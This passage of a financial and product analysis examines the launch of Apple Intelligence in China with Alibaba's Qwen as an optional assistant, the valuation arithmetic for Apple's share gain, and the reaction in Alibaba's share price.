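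The new iPhones will make it hard to measure how Apple Intelligence affects sales in China. The September quarter included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales, according to 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026). Apple entered the holiday season with the iPhone 18 Pro, the iPhone 18 Pro Max and its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo (Apple, 2026). Apple Intelligence was due to reach China in December, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). If Chinese sales rise in the holiday quarter, most of the increase will have come from people who bought before the features arrived.

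The first half of 2027 will be more informative, especially if sales in Greater China start to grow faster than in regions where Apple sells the same phones and has offered AI for longer. The gap would have to be large to suggest that AI was the cause, because growth in Greater China exceeded growth in the Americas by 27 percentage points in late 2025 without Apple Intelligence.

### What would a 5 percent increase be worth?

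Suppose that Apple Intelligence permanently raises Apple's Greater China revenue by 5 percent:

1. Greater China revenue was $82.4 billion in fiscal 2026, and 5 percent of that is $4.1 billion.
2. In the first nine months of the year, Apple's operating profit in the region was 43.8 percent of revenue, before research and head-office costs. Selling more phones in China would not raise those costs much. At that margin, the extra profit is $1.8 billion a year.
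3. Apple paid tax at a rate of 17.6 percent over the same nine months, which leaves about $1.5 billion.
4. In July, Apple's shares cost about 36 times the company's expected yearly earnings, according to Webull. At that multiple, $1.5 billion a year is worth about $53 billion.

Apple's market value rose by about $185 billion on 15 July. That figure is based on the 4.03 percent rise in its share price to $327.54, reported in *Apple Intelligence Approved in China via Alibaba's Qwen AI* (Park, 2026), and the 14.594 billion shares listed in Apple's filing.

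| Lasting rise in Greater China revenue | Extra profit a year, after tax | Value at 36 times earnings | Share of Apple's gain on 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.6 billion | $21 billion | 12% |
| 5% | $1.5 billion | $53 billion | 29% |
| 10% | $3.0 billion | $107 billion | 58% |
| 17% | $5.1 billion | $182 billion | 98% |

Apple Intelligence would have to raise Greater China revenue by about 17 percent permanently to justify the whole gain, and nothing in the survey or sales evidence supports an effect that large. But only $70 billion to $80 billion of the gain was specific to Apple, and a lasting 5 percent increase in Greater China revenue would justify most of that.

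These values are probably too high. If investors had already thought approval 50 percent likely, the news would have added only half of the $53 billion. The assumed margin may also be too high. Apple's operating margin in Greater China was 39.4 percent in the June quarter, and using that figure would reduce the total to $48 billion. At a multiple of 20, which is closer to what investors pay for slower-growing companies, the original estimate falls to $30 billion.

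Whether the increase lasts matters far more than any of these adjustments. If iPhone owners replace their phones a year early because of Apple Intelligence, Apple sells more phones this year and fewer next year. A 5 percent rise that lasted only one year would earn Apple about $1.5 billion, less than 1 percent of its gain in market value on 15 July.

The increase would last only if people replaced their iPhones more often from then on, or if Apple won customers from other brands and kept them. The challenge to Huawei that Mishra described would therefore be worth much more to Apple than a rush of upgrades by existing customers. There was no sign of that challenge by the autumn. IDC estimated that Huawei's shipments rose 17.3 percent in the September quarter, while Apple's fell.

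## Did the product announced in October match what was expected in July?

The product only partly matched what was expected. Several reports in July said Qwen would power Apple Intelligence in China. In the product that Apple and Alibaba described on 31 October, Apple's own models run the features, and Qwen is an optional extra in three of them. Apple left out Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, and is starting with iPhones. In early December 2026, Apple was still testing the software and planned to release it publicly by the end of the month.

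Alibaba's July statement has proved more accurate than the headlines about it. The company had called Qwen "an AI capability" within Apple Intelligence, which fairly describes what developers received in November. Techlicious wrote that Qwen "will power" the text and image features on all four of Apple's operating systems. Quartz (2026) noted that Apple had been withholding the rebuilt Siri in China until it met regulatory requirements, and called this "a condition now resolved". Daring Fireball more cautiously treated the registration as an initial approval for the features Apple first showed in 2024.

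| | Expectation in July | Product described in the autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's role | The model behind the text and image features | An optional assistant inside Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence |
| Siri AI | No longer held up by regulation | Left out |
| Devices | iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro | iPhones first |
| Creating images | Part of what Qwen would offer | No Image Playground, and only the older Genmoji |
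| Release | No date | December 2026 |

At least one outlet, ChannelNews, pointed out in July that the approval covered only iPhones and that the timing for Apple's other products was unclear.

### From registration to beta

The first sign of a smaller role for Qwen came on 14 August. Three unnamed people told Reuters that Apple had trained a large language model for China, according to AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). Apple had previously leaned towards using its Chinese partners' models. Its own model would give it more control over how the features worked and make it the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own AI model in China.

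The same people said that Alibaba had supported the training, but did not explain how. "Support" could mean anything from renting Apple computing power to supplying Chinese text or helping the model pass the regulator's tests. Reuters said it was unclear how Apple's model and the Chinese ones would work together. An investor who had bought Alibaba's shares expecting Qwen to run Apple Intelligence now had good reason to doubt that it would.

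Apple also needed a second regulator's consent. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms, issues the network access permits that phones need in China. On 29 September Apple renewed the permits for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models and added the registration numbers of three AI models, according to 凤凰网's *国行iPhone 15 Pro及以上机型新增Apple智能和通义千问备案，支持机型与Apple智能吻合* (2026). The three were Apple Intelligence, Qwen, and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's model for generating images and video. Apple did not update the permits for the ordinary iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which can't run Apple Intelligence.

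Qwen's registration number ends in 20230901 and Apple's includes 20250616, which look like dates. If Apple's is the date on which officials numbered its application, Apple had applied by then, almost thirteen months before the CAC completed the registration in July 2026. That would fit the Financial Times report of June 2025 that Apple's applications had stalled.

Judging by the permits, investors in July may have underestimated how much regulatory work was left. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) described the July registration as an initial clearance and said Apple needed another before it could launch to consumers. Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive, had also been fairly guarded. After the registration, he said Apple was taking the first concrete steps towards launching specially adapted features in mainland China, according to InternetUA's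 *Китай схвалив використання ШІ від Alibaba в смартфоні iPhone* (2026).

ChinaTechNews relayed a Bloomberg report of 14 October that Apple would bring a basic set of features to China in December with iOS 27.3. Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* that Apple confirmed the plan on its Chinese website on Saturday 31 October. Alibaba published its own statement the same day.

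Developers in mainland China could turn on the features from 4 November, when Apple released the first beta (test version) of iOS 27.3. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reported that they needed only a compatible iPhone and the update. This was the first time Apple had intentionally made Apple Intelligence available in China, after an accidental release in March.

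Apple released the third beta on 1 December, two weeks after the second, and still planned to release the finished version that month, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). A day later, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) also described the launch as scheduled for December. By then, ordinary iPhone owners in China had been waiting about four and a half months since the regulator's notice and more than two years since the American launch.

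### What the release includes

Apple's customers elsewhere have had most of the features since 2024 or 2025. The table combines the lists in TechNode, Constantin and MacDailyNews.

| Feature | What it does | Can users call on Qwen? |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Answers spoken and typed requests | Yes, for broader questions and more detailed answers |
| Writing Tools | Proofreads, rewrites and summarises text | Yes, for drafting new text |
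| Visual Intelligence | Gives information about what the camera sees | Yes, for questions about images |
| Live Translation | Translates messages and calls | No |
| Clean Up | Removes unwanted objects from photos | No |
| Genmoji | Makes custom emoji from a description | No |
| Summaries | Shortens emails and notifications | No |

"No" means neither company has announced a role for Qwen there. The release also includes suggested replies and a photo search that accepts ordinary phrases.

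The biggest omission is Siri AI, the assistant that Apple presented in June. The Chinese release has the older Siri, which lets people type their requests and, according to Apple, now follows a conversation better. Chinese regulation may not be the only reason for the omission. Hüber noted in *Qwen-Chatbot* that Siri AI was also missing in the European Union.

Apple built Siri AI on Google's Gemini, and the CAC has not announced a registration for Gemini. To offer the assistant in China, Apple would probably have to use another model. Candidates include Apple's own China model, Qwen and Baidu's models. If Apple chose Qwen, Alibaba would get something close to the role that the July headlines described, but neither Apple nor Alibaba has announced such a plan.

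Image Playground, Apple's app for generating pictures, is missing as well, along with the newer version of Genmoji. In July the South China Morning Post paraphrased an Alibaba representative as promising image generation. In its October statement, Alibaba promised understanding of text and images and "content generation", which could mean text alone, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026). But Apple added Alibaba's image model to the phones' permits, so it may plan to offer image generation later.

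Reports differ on how much text the software will write. Bloomberg expected limited text generation, according to ChinaTechNews, while MacDailyNews listed composing among the Writing Tools and said Qwen would write drafts from scratch. Both could be right if Apple's model only edits existing text, so that a user who wants a new letter has to turn on Qwen.

### An optional assistant or the underlying model?

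An underlying model powers a feature, whether or not the user knows it is there. An optional assistant is a separate service that the user can connect, and the phone passes certain requests to it. If the supplier of an underlying model withdrew, the feature would stop working, whereas losing an optional assistant would only deprive the phone of some answers.

For users in China, Apple's model summarises long emails and can proofread replies. If a user has turned Qwen on and asks Siri to explain a chart in an attached PDF, the phone can pass the question to Qwen. Users who never turn Qwen on should still get email summaries, proofreading, translations and photo editing.

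Constantin reported that the features run on Apple's own models and described Qwen as something users can draw on. Hüber compared the arrangement to the ChatGPT connection that Apple introduced in 2024, and MacDailyNews stated that Qwen takes ChatGPT's place. MacDailyNews also wrote that Apple integrated Qwen to power a long list of features, including Clean Up and email summaries. That claim is inconsistent with its own comparison to ChatGPT and with Apple's announcement as Constantin reported it.

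Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, described a much larger role, telling Xinhua that a top global hardware maker was using a Chinese model as its "primary system-level AI backbone" in China for the first time. The companies' descriptions don't support "primary", because users can decline Qwen and it has no announced part in most of the features. "System-level" is easier to defend, since people can use Qwen from Siri and other parts of the operating system without opening Alibaba's app.

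Wang may still be partly right, because Apple has not explained how it built its China model. If Apple built it by further training an open-weight Qwen model, every feature would rely on Alibaba's technology, even with the Qwen option switched off. The August report that Alibaba supported the training is consistent with that. But Apple has years of experience building its own models and could have started from one of those. Hüber found in November that the model's role in the announced features was still undisclosed.

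Apple's service outside China also shows where Qwen could have a larger part. It has three layers, as a July column, DoNews' *千问补课苹果AI：阿里有了自己的“豆包手机”* (2026), explained:

1. A small Apple model with about 3 billion parameters handles light tasks on the phone.
2. Apple's own servers, a system called Private Cloud Compute, handle harder ones.
3. ChatGPT takes the most complex requests.

The column argued that Apple needed a Chinese model in the cloud because it could not copy this arrangement in China. Qwen clearly fills the third layer, but it is less certain whether it fills the second. MacDailyNews reported that cloud requests in China go to local servers instead of Private Cloud Compute, but did not identify who runs those servers or which model they use.

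The second layer could matter more to Alibaba's shareholders than the third. The extra cloud work Citi hopes for depends on how many requests reach Alibaba's data centres. Qwen answers requests in the cloud, which helps Citi's case. But if Apple's model handles everything else on another company's servers, Alibaba gets only the requests that users choose to send to Qwen.

Alibaba may also do the filtering of Apple's output that Bloomberg reported in 2025. MacDailyNews reported that iPhones sold in mainland China download a "local security mechanism" for filtering content. If Alibaba supplies it, the company could influence almost every answer, even if Qwen wrote none of them. Neither Apple nor Alibaba has confirmed this.

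According to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, Bloomberg also reported that Baidu would provide Visual Intelligence and search. That seems inconsistent with the October product, which offers Qwen in three places, including Visual Intelligence. Baidu may be supplying image search without being named, or Apple may have changed its plans. Neither Constantin's article on Apple's announcement nor Xinhua's article on Alibaba's mentioned Baidu. In July, investors had to allow for Alibaba sharing its most visible features with a competitor, so in this respect the October product looks better for Alibaba than they could have known.

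### Who can use Qwen, and on what terms?

Qwen will be available on iPhones bought in China that can run Apple Intelligence, and on iPhones whose location and Apple Account region are both set to China, according to Xinhua. A Beijing resident with a Chinese account can therefore use Qwen on an iPhone bought in Tokyo, but a tourist in Beijing with an American phone and account can't.

This is wider than Bloomberg's 2025 report had suggested. At that time, the Chinese rules were expected to apply only to devices bought in China, and people with foreign phones would keep the original version, according to BGR. iPhones bought in mainland China keep the Chinese version even when their owners travel abroad, MacDailyNews reported.

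The phone must be an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model, and both the phone and Siri must be set to English or simplified Chinese. Counterpoint's July estimate of close to 95 million capable iPhones in China is therefore a rough upper limit on Qwen's audience at launch. iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro will follow once Apple has separate approval for them, according to MacDailyNews.

The number who use Qwen will be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because people have to turn it on and sign in with a Qwen account or through Apple's sign-in service. Some will give up when asked to sign in. But a signed-in user is worth more to Alibaba than an anonymous one, because the company can recognise the same person in its app and perhaps in its shops.

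Many iPhone owners already prefer another AI app to Qwen. ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, against 167 million for Qwen and 129 million for DeepSeek, according to figures cited by DoNews. Alibaba had given a much higher figure for Qwen in March, more than 300 million users, but that was still below Doubao's total. A place inside Siri could help Qwen catch up, but Doubao's users can keep using its app.

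The version of Qwen in Apple's software may also be older than the one in Alibaba's own app. Apple needs the Chinese government's approval to update the AI models, according to ChinaTechNews. Chinese developers release new models every few weeks, so even a short review could leave iPhone owners with an older version. People who want the best model would then have a reason to keep using Alibaba's app.

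Users can choose whether to enable Qwen and what information to share with it, and Alibaba has promised not to train its models on their requests or Qwen's answers, Xinhua reported. The promise doesn't cover how long Alibaba may store requests or whether it would have to give them to the Chinese authorities, so it leaves open the question of data sharing that US officials raised in 2025.

The promise also limits what Alibaba gains from the partnership. AI companies use real conversations to learn which answers people find useful, and tens of millions of iPhone owners would have provided many such conversations. If Alibaba keeps its word, the partnership will bring it users and perhaps income, but it won't directly improve Qwen.

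### Alibaba's shares after the first jump

Alibaba's shares gained 27.4 percent in July, but most of that gain came on days when Apple was not the main news. The jump on 8 July, after the company's earnings outlook leaked, was more than twice as large as the rise on 15 July.

Alibaba's shares rose again on 20 July, this time alongside a new Qwen model, but Hong Kong's other technology shares rose nearly as much that day, and Alibaba's fell sharply four days later. Any value investors saw in the new model added little to the share price.

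Investors already knew most of what was in the product by the time Apple announced it. Bloomberg had reported the December date and the absence of Siri AI more than two weeks earlier, and Reuters had reported on Apple's own model in August. The announcement came on a Saturday, so Monday 2 November was the first day anyone could trade on it.

Investors' reaction that Monday remains unclear. EconoTimes quoted only the price of a crypto-linked contract and warned that it was not the price of Alibaba's ADSs. Such contracts trade in small amounts among different people, so they are a poor guide to what shareholders in New York or Hong Kong thought.

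Even an exact closing price would be of limited use. Suppose the Apple news added $4.8 billion to Alibaba's market value in July, the estimate after subtracting the rise in other US-listed Chinese shares. If investors had decided on 2 November that the deal was worthless and erased that whole gain, the shares would have fallen by about 1.7 percent at July's valuation. Alibaba's shares often move that much on a day without news. A milder disappointment, for example over Qwen being optional, would have caused a smaller fall that was practically impossible to detect.

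Alibaba's price level in early December is also unconfirmed, and by then many things besides Apple could have affected it. EconoTimes reported on 2 November that Deutsche Bank had found technology shares down about 11 percent in three weeks, while the rest of the S&P 500 had gained nearly 6 percent. With a beta of 1, Alibaba's abnormal return over those weeks would differ by about 17 percentage points depending on which of the two groups was the benchmark. On 15 July, the choice between the S&P 500 and the index of Chinese shares had changed the result by less than 3 points.
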